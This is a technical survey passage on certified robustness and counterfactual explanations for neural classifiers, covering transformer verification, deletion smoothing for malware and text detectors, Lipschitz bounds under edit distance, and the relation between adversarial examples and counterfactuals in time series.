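For convolutional networks with small Keras embeddings, the lower bound on some IMDB reviews exceeded the diameter. This proves that replacing any single word in those reviews with another from the vocabulary cannot change the class, even if the new word makes no sense. With ten-dimensional embeddings, the average lower bound on IMDB was 2.1, compared with a diameter of 3.2.

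Certified radii fell sharply as the number of dimensions grew. On SST, the lower bound for the Keras embedding fell from 0.278 of the diameter with five dimensions to 0.002 with a hundred, while accuracy rose from 75% to 82%. On AG News, the five-dimensional model was only 41% accurate, so its larger certified radius is of limited value.

Perturbing more words at once also shrinks the radius. For the five-dimensional Keras embedding on AG News, the average lower bound was 0.072 for one word, 0.029 for two and 0.025 for three. *Counter-fitting*, which adjusts an embedding to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, roughly doubled the one-word bound to 0.145.

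LSTMs were less robust to changes in the first few words of a text, while convolutional networks had no such weakness. An LSTM carries the effect of an early word through every later step. Networks trained on long texts were more robust than those trained on short ones, probably because their decisions depended on more words.

### Whether the replacement explains the decision

One of the news stories begins "dell exits lowend china consumer pc market". The classifier labeled it science and technology, but replacing "china" with "u.s." changed the label to world news. The story is still about the computer business, so this is an adversarial example as well as a counterfactual. Since one word is the smallest possible substitution, the minimum change in Hamming distance is exactly 1.

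Replacing "china" with "u.s." changed the label, which shows that the prediction was fragile but does not single out "china" as the reason for it. The classifier's confidence was only 0.53, and the search found a replacement that changed the label for 47 of the 48 words it considered. Replacing "exits" with "misses" also changed the label. In another technology story, where the confidence was 0.86, the search found no such replacement for any of 42 words.

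A counterfactual is more informative when few words in the text have one. In a sports story, the search found counterfactuals for only 3 of 33 words, including one that replaced "championship" with "wrestling" and changed the label to world news. La Malfa and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied on a few key words.

They also used the lower bound for each word to measure its importance, reasoning that a word matters more if a smaller movement might change the class. In one positive film review, this measure picked out "many". LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around the input, had missed it. The tree search then confirmed that replacing "many" with "worst" made the review negative. Without such a check, a small lower bound can mean either that the word is sensitive or that the proof is loose.

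### The gap between points and words

The two bounds can stay far apart even with a perfect verifier and a perfect search. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding has two words, at 0 and 1, and the class changes at 0.4. The maximal safe radius of the word at 0 is 0.4, so no valid certificate can exceed 0.4. A search over words can only give an upper bound of 1, because the points between 0.4 and 1 belong to the other class but don't correspond to words.

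A certificate in this space is safe because it covers every point within the certified distance, including words. If the class is constant up to distance 0.3, no substitution by a word within 0.3 changes it. But the certificate can be very loose. Suppose the other class occupies only the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The word at 1 is then in the original class, so no substitution changes the prediction, but the radius is still 0.4.

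The problem is worse in many dimensions because words fill so little of the space. The 50-dimensional Keras embedding contains 88,587 words, while a 50-dimensional cube has about 10¹⁵ corners. Most of the points a certificate has to cover don't correspond to any text.

### Optimal robust explanations

Restricting how far each word can move also makes it possible to compute useful sufficient reasons for text. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) defines a *robust explanation* as a set of words that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction even if every other word moves anywhere within a given neighborhood. An *optimal* robust explanation is one with the lowest total cost, which is the smallest such set when every word has the same cost.

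An ordinary sufficient reason allows any change to the words outside it, so often no word can be left out. For example, the film-review program gives "the acting is good" a total of 1. Changing any word other than "good" to "bad" lowers the total to 0 and changes the label. Changing "good" can also change the label, so the only sufficient reason is the whole review.

The neighborhoods matter just as much for "a warm funny moving film", which has a total of 3:

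| What a free word may become | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|
| any word | "warm", "funny" and "moving" |
| for positive words, a positive or neutral word; for neutral words, another neutral word | any one of the three positive words |
| a word with the same score | the empty set |

The last row is local robustness. The empty set is a robust explanation exactly when the prediction is constant over all the neighborhoods, and the method then reports no words. If the neighborhoods are too large, the explanation may contain every word. For one network and the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", letting each word move by only 0.1 in the embedding made the whole review the smallest explanation.

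La Malfa and colleagues mostly used a different neighborhood, the smallest box that contains the k nearest words in the embedding. The box is easy for a verifier to handle, but it also contains points that are not words. An explanation computed with the box is valid for every real replacement inside it, but may include words that would be unnecessary if only those replacements were considered.

With the neighborhoods fixed, each optimal robust explanation is a sufficient reason in the bounded space, so the duality with contrastive explanations still holds. One of the two algorithms uses this duality much as the enumeration for automata does. It proposes sets of words to fix until a neural-network verifier confirms that one of them guarantees the prediction. Each failed proposal yields a counterexample that narrows the search. Counterexamples that change few words help most, so La Malfa and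 colleagues added a fast search for them. For the text "insanely hilarious!", this search cut the running time from 88 to 9 seconds. The other algorithm looks for the largest set of words that can be left free. Neither algorithm was always faster. One tweet took the first algorithm 1,521 seconds and the second less than half a second, while another took them 159 and 931 seconds.

The experiments used 40 texts from each of three sentiment datasets, with up to 100 words per text. The networks were small, with at most about 20,000 parameters and five-dimensional embeddings. The explanations were mostly short and consistent with the predicted sentiment, but those for weaker models included words such as "film" and "and".

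Some explanations helped identify errors. One network labeled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and the explanation showed that the network relied on "not" without accounting for how it reversed "dreadful". The method can also test for bias by forbidding certain words in the explanation. If no robust explanation exists without them, changing only those words can change the prediction. For a review that mentioned Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor, every robust explanation included a proper name. That test allowed large changes because it used the 375 nearest words for each position. The box may therefore have contained a point that changed the class without containing a word that did.

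La Malfa and colleagues also tested *Anchors*, a popular method that looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same in nearly all random variations of the text. On film reviews, its explanations for fully connected networks had an average precision of 99.6%, but only 12.5% of them were robust over the boxes. For convolutional networks, the precision was 99.5% and none were robust. Anchors is not designed to give worst-case guarantees, and the boxes include points that its random texts cannot reach. Even so, the result shows that a high success rate on random samples implies little about the nearest counterfactual. Their method can repair such an explanation by finding the fewest extra words that make it robust.

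### How verification reached transformers

The networks in these experiments had no attention layers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first method for verifying transformers, also based on linear relaxation. Attention creates three difficulties:

- To decide how much attention one position pays to another, a transformer multiplies a *query* vector from the first by a *key* vector from the second. Both can change with the input, so the verifier has to bound products of two unknowns.
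- *Softmax* turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. A change in one score therefore affects every weight.
- Each position's output depends on every position's input, so the cost of tracking all these dependencies grows with the square of the text's length.

Shi and colleagues bound each product between two planes. For example, if q and k both lie between 1 and 3, then qk ≥ q + k − 1, because (q − 1)(k − 1) cannot be negative. This bound is exact when either number is 1, but at q = k = 3 it gives 5, while the true product is 9. To reduce the computation the dependencies require, they express the output of each attention layer directly in terms of the few words that may change. In a test on smaller models, this cut the time from about 140 seconds to about 25 with almost no loss of precision.

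They verified sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, on ten correctly classified examples per model. For changes to one word, they also checked every word in the vocabulary, so their upper bound is the exact distance to the nearest word that changes the class. The table gives average l2 distances.

| Dataset | Layers | Certified radius | Nearest word that changes the class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
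| SST | 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

The distance to the nearest word hardly changed with depth, but the certified radius fell by more than half on SST and by 85% on Yelp. This suggests that errors in the relaxation accumulate from layer to layer, although the boundary may also have moved closer at points that are not words. A simpler method that tracks only the range of each number did far worse, with a certified radius below one billionth for the three-layer models.

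Shi and colleagues made verification easier by removing the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization, which also helps transformers compute parity. This barely reduced accuracy, but the certificates apply only to the modified models, not to standard transformers. At the time, Shi and colleagues considered large pretrained models such as BERT too difficult to verify with useful precision.

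*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) computed the minimum change exactly by replacing softmax with *sparsemax*. Sparsemax also produces weights that sum to 1, but it consists of straight pieces, which an optimization program can represent exactly with yes/no variables. The transformers had about 1,600 neurons and predicted whether a car was about to leave its lane from one second of driving data. Even though only the last of the ten time steps could change, the fastest version took nearly four minutes per example on average.

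A conventional network of similar size was slightly less accurate than the transformer but no less robust. The transformer's minimum change was larger on 26 of 60 examples, smaller on 32 and equal on two. In a second test, five conventional networks were robust at an l1 distance of 0.01 on all 100 examples, while five transformers were robust on 69. These are small models for one task, so the comparison may not hold for text.

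### Transformer verification in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods give tighter bounds but are still applied to small models. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe the field as still at a very early stage. They tighten the bounds on products in attention with a second plane. For q and k between 1 and 3, the second plane gives qk ≥ 3q + 3k − 9, which is exact when either number is 3. At q = k = 1 it gives −3, while the first plane gives the correct value of 1.

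Liu and colleagues use a weighted average of the two planes, which is still a plane and still a valid bound. Taking the higher plane at each point would be more precise, but the result would no longer be flat, and tracking the combinations through the network would take exponential time. They show that choosing the weight is the same problem as choosing the slope α for a ReLU unit. One version of their method uses the area rule to pick one of the two planes, and another adjusts all the weights gradually, much as in training a network, until the proof succeeds.

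They tested ten sentiment classifiers on 140 problems each, changing a single word in each problem. The classifiers were transformers with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. The version with adjustable weights certified a larger radius than Shi and colleagues' method, by a factor of up to 3.6 on the six-layer transformers and up to about 2.7 on TinyBERT. With one layer, the methods performed similarly. The radius is measured in embedding space, so a certified radius several times larger may still cover no additional word.

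Softmax is the other main source of imprecision. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of the problem exactly. It finds the lowest possible weighted average of the positions' contributions to the final result, given those contributions and the range of each attention score.

The minimum provably occurs when the positions with the lowest contributions have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. With K positions, a program can therefore sort the contributions and test K + 1 cutoffs instead of all 2ᴷ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

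For example, suppose three positions contribute −1, 1 and 2, and the exponential of each score lies between 1 and 2. The four cutoffs give averages of 0.67, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.67, so the minimum is 0.25. Bounding each weight separately gives only 0.1, because it allows weights that do not sum to 1.

The experiments used image classifiers with a single attention block. For one model distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify rose from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. The result is the best possible if the verifier knows only each score's range, but in a real network the scores depend on one another, so the worst combination may never occur. Deeper models with standard layer normalization would add further imprecision.

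### Certificates defined over words

Another approach avoids much of the empty space by listing the permitted replacements. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both give each word a set of synonyms, chosen from its nearest neighbors in the embedding, and try to prove that the class stays the same for every combination. If each word in a 20-word text has eight synonyms, there are 9²⁰ combinations, or about 12 billion billion, which is too many for a verifier to test one by one.

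This kind of certificate covers changes to every word at once, while most of the transformer results cover changes to only one. But it doesn't cover replacements outside the lists. A proof for the Dell story would rule out a changed prediction when "china" is replaced with "u.s." only if "u.s." were on the list for "china". Nearest neighbors can also include antonyms. Substituting an antonym may change the correct label, and then the prediction should change too.

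Proofs about the calculations inside large language models are still infeasible. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point out that existing guarantees instead concern a procedure wrapped around the model, the model's behavior over a distribution of prompts, or rules that a monitor enforces while the model runs.

*CluCERT* (2025) takes the first of these routes with *smoothing*, which bases the answer on many randomly altered copies of the input. If one answer is common enough among the copies, changing a few words in the original cannot change the smoothed answer. The experiments used 1,000 altered copies per input and covered film reviews, news stories and mathematical word problems. The certified radius is measured in words, so it is a lower bound on the minimum change in Hamming distance, but only for the permitted substitutions. The bound holds with high probability because it is estimated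 from random samples. It applies only to the smoothed procedure, so the language model on its own may still change its answer after a single substitution.

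## Byte and character classifiers: guarantees under insertions and deletions

Typing errors often add or drop characters, and files can gain or lose bytes. Certificates for substitutions do not cover these changes. One insertion or deletion can shift every later symbol, so two inputs a few edits apart can differ at every position. For example, deleting the "s" at the start of "stale" and adding one at the end gives "tales", which differs from "stale" at all five positions.

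The gap matters most where someone has a reason to exploit it. Some malware detectors read a program as raw bytes, and attackers evade them by inserting bytes as well as overwriting them. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) estimates that testing every file within 128 byte edits of a given file would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries. For a finite automaton, a shortest-path search finds the exact minimum change under insertions and deletions. For neural networks, there are two ways to certify a lower bound on that change.

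### Voting over copies with random deletions

Like CluCERT, RS-Del uses smoothing. It makes altered copies of the input by deleting each symbol independently with probability p. An ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, labels the copies, and RS-Del returns the most common label. Let μ be the probability that the base classifier gives that label to a random copy.

If r edits turn x into x′, the vote share cannot fall far, because many copies of the two inputs are the same:

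- For r substitutions, imagine deleting the same positions from x and x′. With probability p^r, all the altered symbols disappear and the two copies are identical. The class can lose votes only in the other cases, which have probability 1 − p^r. Its share at x′ is therefore at least μ − 1 + p^r.
- For r insertions, all the added symbols disappear from a copy of x′ with probability p^r. What remains has the same distribution as a copy of x, so the share at x′ is at least p^r × μ.
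- For r deletions, a copy of x loses the same r symbols anyway with probability p^r, and then has the same distribution as a copy of x′. If μ′ is the share at x′, then μ ≤ p^r × μ′ + 1 − p^r. Hence μ′ is at least (μ − 1 + p^r) / p^r.

The bound for substitutions is the lowest. Huang and colleagues prove that it also holds for every mixture of r edits, by comparing x and x′ through their longest common subsequence, the longest list of symbols that appears in both in the same order. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, the prediction cannot change while μ − 1 + p^r is at least 0.5. The certified radius is therefore

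R = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down

For example, with a vote share of 0.99 and a deletion probability of 0.9, the share after six edits is at least 0.99 − 1 + 0.531 = 0.521. After seven, the bound is 0.468, which is below 0.5, so R = 6. Against deletions alone, the same vote share would give a radius of 37.

The deletion rate p also caps the radius. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 6 edits at p = 0.9, compared with 138 at p = 0.995. However, a higher rate leaves the base classifier with less of the input.

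Computing the exact vote share would require checking every possible set of deletions, and their number doubles with each extra symbol. In the experiments, RS-Del instead used 1,000 random copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to find a lower bound on μ. The certificate holds with 95% confidence and requires no knowledge of how the base classifier works.

### The malware experiment

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MalConv, a convolutional network that reads up to 2 MB of a program's bytes. They trained it on files with random deletions and used two collections of Windows programs, Sleipnir2 (about 13,900 test files) and VTFeed (about 27,800).

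| Dataset | Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median certified radius, in bytes | Radius for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | – | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 |

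With 99.5% of bytes deleted, the detector correctly classified 91% of the Sleipnir2 files and certified each of them to a radius of at least 128 bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that so little of a file is enough because clues such as file size and byte frequencies survive deletion, and other clues occur in several places. Results were worse on VTFeed, where accuracy fell by 12 percentage points for a radius of 68 bytes.

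A radius of 128 bytes is useful against some attacks. When the researchers ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of VTFeed files, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. Two published attacks that alter file headers also typically change fewer than 128 bytes. Other attacks change tens of kilobytes or several megabytes, far more than any certificate in the table covers.

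The median radius nearly equals the cap at every deletion rate. At a 99.5% deletion rate, for instance, a sample of 4,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 137, even if all the copies receive the same label. The radius therefore depends mainly on the chosen deletion rate and does little to distinguish files near the decision boundary from files far away.

Moving the threshold shifts protection from one class to the other. If the detector labels a file malicious when only 5% of its copies look malicious, the median radius rises from 137 to 578 for malicious files and falls from 137 to 10 for benign files. The detector still misses about 7% of malware because the researchers also adjusted the base classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5%.

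Voting is slow. Certifying the Sleipnir2 test set at a 95% deletion rate took 65 hours of computing, while classifying it with the ordinary network took five minutes.

### Deleting words

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) extended the method to more than two classes, using the gap between the two highest vote shares. They applied it to text by deleting whole words, and their base classifier was RoBERTa, fine-tuned on texts with missing words.

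| Task | Accuracy without voting | Accuracy with voting | Median certified radius, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Film reviews lost the most accuracy, perhaps because a single word such as "not" can decide the sentiment. These certificates treat anything between two spaces as a word, so any number of typing errors within one word counts as one edit. An extra space inside a word counts as two edits, a substitution and an insertion.

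A fixed deletion rate suits some text lengths better than others. At 90%, a 20-word text keeps about two words, while a 500-word text keeps about 50. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate for longer texts, which can lose more words and still be recognizable. This makes the proof harder, because an insertion or deletion changes the length and therefore the deletion rate. Compared with earlier smoothing methods, AdaptDel increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average across four text tasks and lowered accuracy by at most two points.

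### Limiting how far one edit can move the score

A *Lipschitz constant* limits how much a classifier's score can change per unit of distance. The film-review program has a constant of 2 per word edit, because a replacement changes the total by at most 2 and an insertion or deletion by at most 1. The review "a warm funny moving film" has a total of 3, so no single edit can flip its label.

More generally, the *margin* is the winning class's score minus another class's score. Dividing the margin by the constant and rounding down gives a number of edits too small to put the other class ahead. The certified radius is the smallest such number over all the other classes.

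*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) calculates a constant for convolutional networks that read text one character at a time. Its method, LipsLev, follows an edit through the network layer by layer. Inside the network the text is a sequence of vectors, so LipsLev replaces Levenshtein distance with the *ERP distance*. To compute it, insert zero vectors anywhere in the two sequences until their lengths match, then add up the distances between vectors at the same position. The ERP distance is the smallest total possible. For (3, 5, 2) and (3, 2) it is 5, because inserting a zero gives (3, 0, 2), which differs from the longer sequence only at the 5.

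The constant for the whole network is the product of the constants for its parts:

- The embedding turns each character into a vector. Inserting or deleting a character moves the sequence by at most the length of the longest vector, and replacing one moves it by at most the largest distance between two vectors. The constant is the larger of these two numbers.
- A convolution combines the vectors in each window of q neighboring positions, with a separate set of weights for each place in the window. A replaced vector meets each set once as the window moves along, so the constant is the sum of the sizes of the q sets.
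- ReLU units, and the sum over all positions that follows them, have a constant of 1.
- The output layer's constant is the size of the difference between the two classes' weights.

The paper's proof step for convolutions is correct for substitutions but fails for insertions and deletions. Inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the ERP distance, but it separates neighbors that shared a window. With a window of two and both weights equal to 1, (3, −1) becomes (3, 2, −1), while (3, 0, −1) becomes (3, 3, −1, −1). The inputs are at distance 0 and the outputs at distance 2, so no constant multiple of the input distance can bound the output distance.

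The final formula can also fail. Suppose "a" has the value 1 and "b" the value −1, and a window of 12 has weights that alternate between 1 and −1. The formula gives a constant of 12 × 2 = 24, but repeating one letter in the middle of a long text "ababab..." lowers the score by 30. For a network with one convolution, multiplying the constant by the window length q makes it large enough, since an insertion disturbs at most q windows. However, this also divides every margin-to-constant ratio by q.

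### Certified accuracy and speed

The experiments used the published constant and networks with one convolution and windows of 5 or 10 characters. The table gives results for one of the method's three versions, the one that measures vectors by l1 distance. Each figure is the share of texts that the network classified correctly and that also passed the test.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Every one-character edit tested | LipsLev, distance 1 | LipsLev, distance 2 |
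|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 69.6% | 54.4% | 34.5% | 12.5% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 69.6% | 61.0% | 28.7% | 6.8% |

LipsLev's figures at distance 1 are all below those from exhaustive testing, which is consistent with valid certificates for these networks but does not prove them valid. There was no exhaustive test at distance 2.

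The exhaustive test also finds counterfactuals. On AG-News, about 22% of correctly classified stories had one a single character edit away. With two edits, an attack reduced accuracy on the same dataset to 37.8%, while LipsLev certified only 12.5% of stories, so for many others it is unknown whether a counterfactual exists within two edits.

LipsLev is much faster than exhaustive testing because it runs the network only once. It took 1.4 milliseconds per AG-News story, compared with 15 seconds for the exhaustive test, and 14 milliseconds per Fake-News article, compared with 16 minutes. *Interval bound propagation*, an earlier method that tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every number in the network, was slightly slower than exhaustive testing. It had to run the first layers on every edited text, up to 85,686 per story.

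During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, which keeps the constant of the whole network at 1 or less. This lowered accuracy on held-out SST-2 reviews from 86–89% to 63–67%, but LipsLev could not certify any predictions from networks trained without this restriction.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran RS-Del on their own networks. On AG-News, voting lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 50.7% and certified only 3.7% of stories at distance 1. On SST-2, RS-Del certified 21.1% of reviews, slightly more than LipsLev's 18.7%. The comparison puts RS-Del at a disadvantage because it works poorly unless the base classifier has been trained on texts with deletions, and these networks had not been.

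### A distance without a counterfactual

A certified radius R guarantees that the nearest counterfactual is at least R + 1 edits away but does not identify one. A large radius can even rule out a readable explanation. For a Sleipnir2 file with the median radius of 137, any counterfactual changes at least 138 bytes, and an analyst would learn little from a list that long.

For short texts, a certificate can also be a sign that the classifier is wrong. Huang and colleagues note that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word. A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 must give both the same label, so it misclassifies at least one of them. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

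As with CluCERT, the certificate from RS-Del applies only to the voting classifier. Suppose a base classifier labels every text positive except "good fi1m", where the digit 1 replaces the "l". The base classifier's minimum change for the input "good film" is one character. But no copy of "good film" can contain a 1, so the vote is unanimous and the certified radius at p = 0.9 is 6. The certificate is correct, because nearly all copies of "good fi1m" have lost at least one character and the vote there is still positive. However, this radius would badly mislead someone who wants to explain the base classifier's decision. Checking a counterfactual for the voting classifier requires repeating the vote on the altered text.

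A valid Lipschitz certificate applies to the network itself and involves no sampling. However, the certified radius can be far below the true minimum change, because it is calculated as if every edit moved the score by the maximum amount. Brau and colleagues explain that the two are equal for classifiers whose score is the distance to the decision boundary, a property that some classifiers are designed to aim for.

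### How far the methods reach towards large language models

Deletion smoothing needs only a model's outputs, so it could be applied to a large language model that sorts texts into fixed classes. At the settings used for RoBERTa, each certificate would take 5,000 calls to the model, and the model would have to classify texts with most of their words missing.

LipsLev faces more basic obstacles with transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant and do poorly when they read single characters. Most transformers therefore use a tokenizer, which groups characters into tokens, and nobody has a suitable Lipschitz constant for that step. Changing one letter can split a word into several different tokens, so a radius certified in token edits does not guarantee the same radius in character edits. *When Is Noise Response Universal?*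 (2026) found that, at the same noise level, character edits disturbed the token sequences of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama six to seven times as much as word edits did.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a paraphrase can be many edits from the original and still have the same meaning. A certificate that holds for only a few edits therefore rarely covers paraphrases.

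In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) reduce the computation for a smoothing certificate to a single model call. They calibrate a single-call test on a sample of typical inputs so that, on average, it wrongly certifies at most a chosen share of future inputs, such as 5%. A certification is wrong if a permitted change has flipped the prediction. In an image experiment, the single-call test certified 56% of inputs, compared with 70% for the full method, which needed 1,950 calls. Both methods needed another 50 calls to choose the label by vote. Because the guarantee is an average over inputs, certifying an input does not prove a lower bound on the minimum change for that input.

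## Time series: when the smallest change looks like noise

A time series is a list of numbers, such as the voltage of a heartbeat over time. Each number can change by any amount, whereas an edit to a text or a file changes at least one whole symbol. The nearest counterfactual may therefore differ from the original series by a tiny amount at every time step. On a graph, these changes look like noise, and they don't help a person understand why the classifier made its decision.

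### Three distances, three counterfactuals

Suppose a monitor takes 100 vibration readings from a machine. It multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. The weights alternate between 1 and −1, except that the 41st reading has a weight of 2. One series has a total of 10, so it raises an alarm. The table gives the smallest change that brings the total to zero under each distance measure.

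| Distance to minimize | Nearest counterfactual | l1 size | l2 size | l∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | lower step 41 by 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| l2 | change step 41 by 0.194 and every other step by 0.097 | 9.81 | 0.985 | 0.194 |
| l∞ | change every step by 0.099 | 9.90 | 0.990 | 0.099 |

Under l1, a unit of change counts the same at every step, so the smallest counterfactual puts the whole change where it has the most effect. Because l2 squares each change, a single large one adds disproportionately to the distance. Lowering one reading by 5 gives a sum of squares of 25, while spreading the change over all 100 steps gives less than 1.

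For any linear classifier with weights w and a total of s, the l2-nearest change is

−s × w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, here 103. The size of this change is s/‖w‖, or 10/√103 ≈ 0.985. The change has the same shape as the weights, so here it goes up and down at every step. If the readings usually vary by several units, nobody would see a ripple of 0.1.

All three distances measure robustness correctly, but only the l1 counterfactual gives a reason that fits in a sentence: the alarm would not have gone off if the reading at step 41 had been 5 lower. An engineer can check what the machine was doing at that moment. The l2 counterfactual makes 100 small changes to the readings, which is too many to state as a single reason.

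A single altered reading can be a poor explanation too. In *What-If Explanations Over Time*, a survey of counterfactual methods for time series, Schlegel and Seidl (2026) note that changing one step can create a physically impossible jump, so they prefer changes to a continuous stretch of the series. Minimizing l2 distance does not favor such changes. In a series of 100 readings, lowering four neighboring readings by 0.5 and changing all 100 by 0.1 both give an l2 distance of 1, but only the first is easy to see and describe. In the survey's comparison, unconstrained optimization could alter more than 70% of the time steps, while some evolutionary methods, which repeatedly vary and select candidate series, altered as little as 10%.

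### The dispute over adversarial examples

The ripple resembles an *adversarial example*, a slightly altered input that makes a model err. Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but saw two differences. Research on adversarial examples mostly used distance measures that favor small changes to many variables, and the altered images it produced were not "possible worlds" because they did not come from the space of real images.

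Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Changing a single pixel is often enough to make an image classifier err, and this change is sparse and visible but explains nothing. Altered images are also possible in the real world, since they can still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them. Browne and Swift conclude that the two are formally equivalent, because both are found by searching for the x′ closest to x that the model puts in a different class.

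They attribute the difference to what the inputs mean. An income or a grade means something to the person receiving the explanation, but a single pixel, letter or waveform sample means very little by itself. By this account, even the one-step change to the vibration readings explains the alarm only to someone who knows what happened at step 41, such as a valve closing.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they cannot be the same thing. Imagine a perfect classifier, which gives the correct label to every input that has one. Such a classifier still has counterfactuals. For a handwritten 3, the nearest one might be a 9 that looks similar. But it has no adversarial examples, because it never makes a mistake. Freiesleben therefore defines the two separately:

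- A counterfactual is an input in a different class at the smallest possible distance from x. Its true label does not matter.
- An adversarial example is an input in a different class, within a chosen distance of x, that the model misclassifies. It does not have to be the nearest.

Closeness matters more for explanations than for adversarial attacks because a larger change may include irrelevant parts. Suppose a higher income would be enough to get a loan, but the explanation changes both the applicant's income and gender. The applicant would wrongly conclude that gender played a role. An attacker doesn't need to avoid irrelevant changes, and may even prefer a more distant adversarial example because it is more likely to fool other models too.

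Freiesleben also disputes that meaning separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, since adversarial examples exist for meaningful features too. For instance, a loan applicant might get a better result by falsely reporting two more pets. In this view, searches on images mostly produce errors because the training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images from different classes are far apart. An input close to x but in another class is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable there. The same reasoning should apply to long time series.

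The vibration monitor shows a limit of Freiesleben's distinction. If the machine is faulty, the series with the ripple still describes a faulty machine, so "no alarm" is an error and the series is adversarial. If the original alarm was false, "no alarm" is correct and the series is not adversarial. The ripple is equally uninformative in both cases. Misclassification separates adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, but it does not determine whether a change explains anything. Browne and Swift's emphasis on meaning is more useful for that question.

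### When the algorithms give the same answer

Even if counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks are defined differently, algorithms for finding them may return the same input. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) analyzes when this happens.

They first assume that the model's score is linear near x. An attack named DeepFool then makes exactly the l2-nearest change, −s × w / ‖w‖². The method of Wachter and colleagues, with a squared l2 distance and a target score of zero, makes the change

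−s × w / (‖w‖² + λ)

where λ is now the weight on the distance instead of on the prediction error. Both changes point in the same direction, and they coincide as λ approaches 0. For the vibration monitor with λ = 1, the Wachter method divides by 104 instead of 103, so its output is only about 0.009 from DeepFool's. The total is still about 0.1 above zero, so λ has to be smaller to stop the alarm.

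Pawelczyk and colleagues state that the two outputs coincide at λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), but under their formula this happens only as λ approaches 0. Their general upper bound on the distance between the outputs is also very loose here, at about 100 for the monitor with λ = 1.

They derive a simpler bound for two methods that use a *generative model*, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic input. One method produces counterfactuals and the other produces adversarial examples. Both start from the code for x and look for a nearby code whose output the classifier puts in a different class. If they use the same generative model and may change every feature, they solve the same problem, although random sampling can lead them to different solutions. Suppose they find solutions x₁ and x₂ within distances r₁ and r₂ of the starting code. Then

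‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ L × (r₁ + r₂)

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the generative model. The two codes are at most r₁ + r₂ apart because both lie near the same starting point, and the model increases this distance by a factor of at most L.

The experiments used data about people, including data on income and bail decisions. For each person, the researchers ranked the features by how much each algorithm changed them, then compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 when both algorithms used gradients or both used a generative model. For neural networks, it was only 0.63 to 0.70 between the counterfactual method that used a generative model and the gradient-based attacks. The tests covered only tabular data and allowed every feature to change, including ones such as age that people wouldn't be advised to change in practice.

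These results support Browne and Swift's claim that a plain search for the nearest counterfactual is the same procedure as an adversarial attack. The search needs an additional constraint to produce readable output.

### Restricting the search

Methods for time series mostly constrain either where the series may change or what the new values may be. Schlegel and Seidl describe several approaches:

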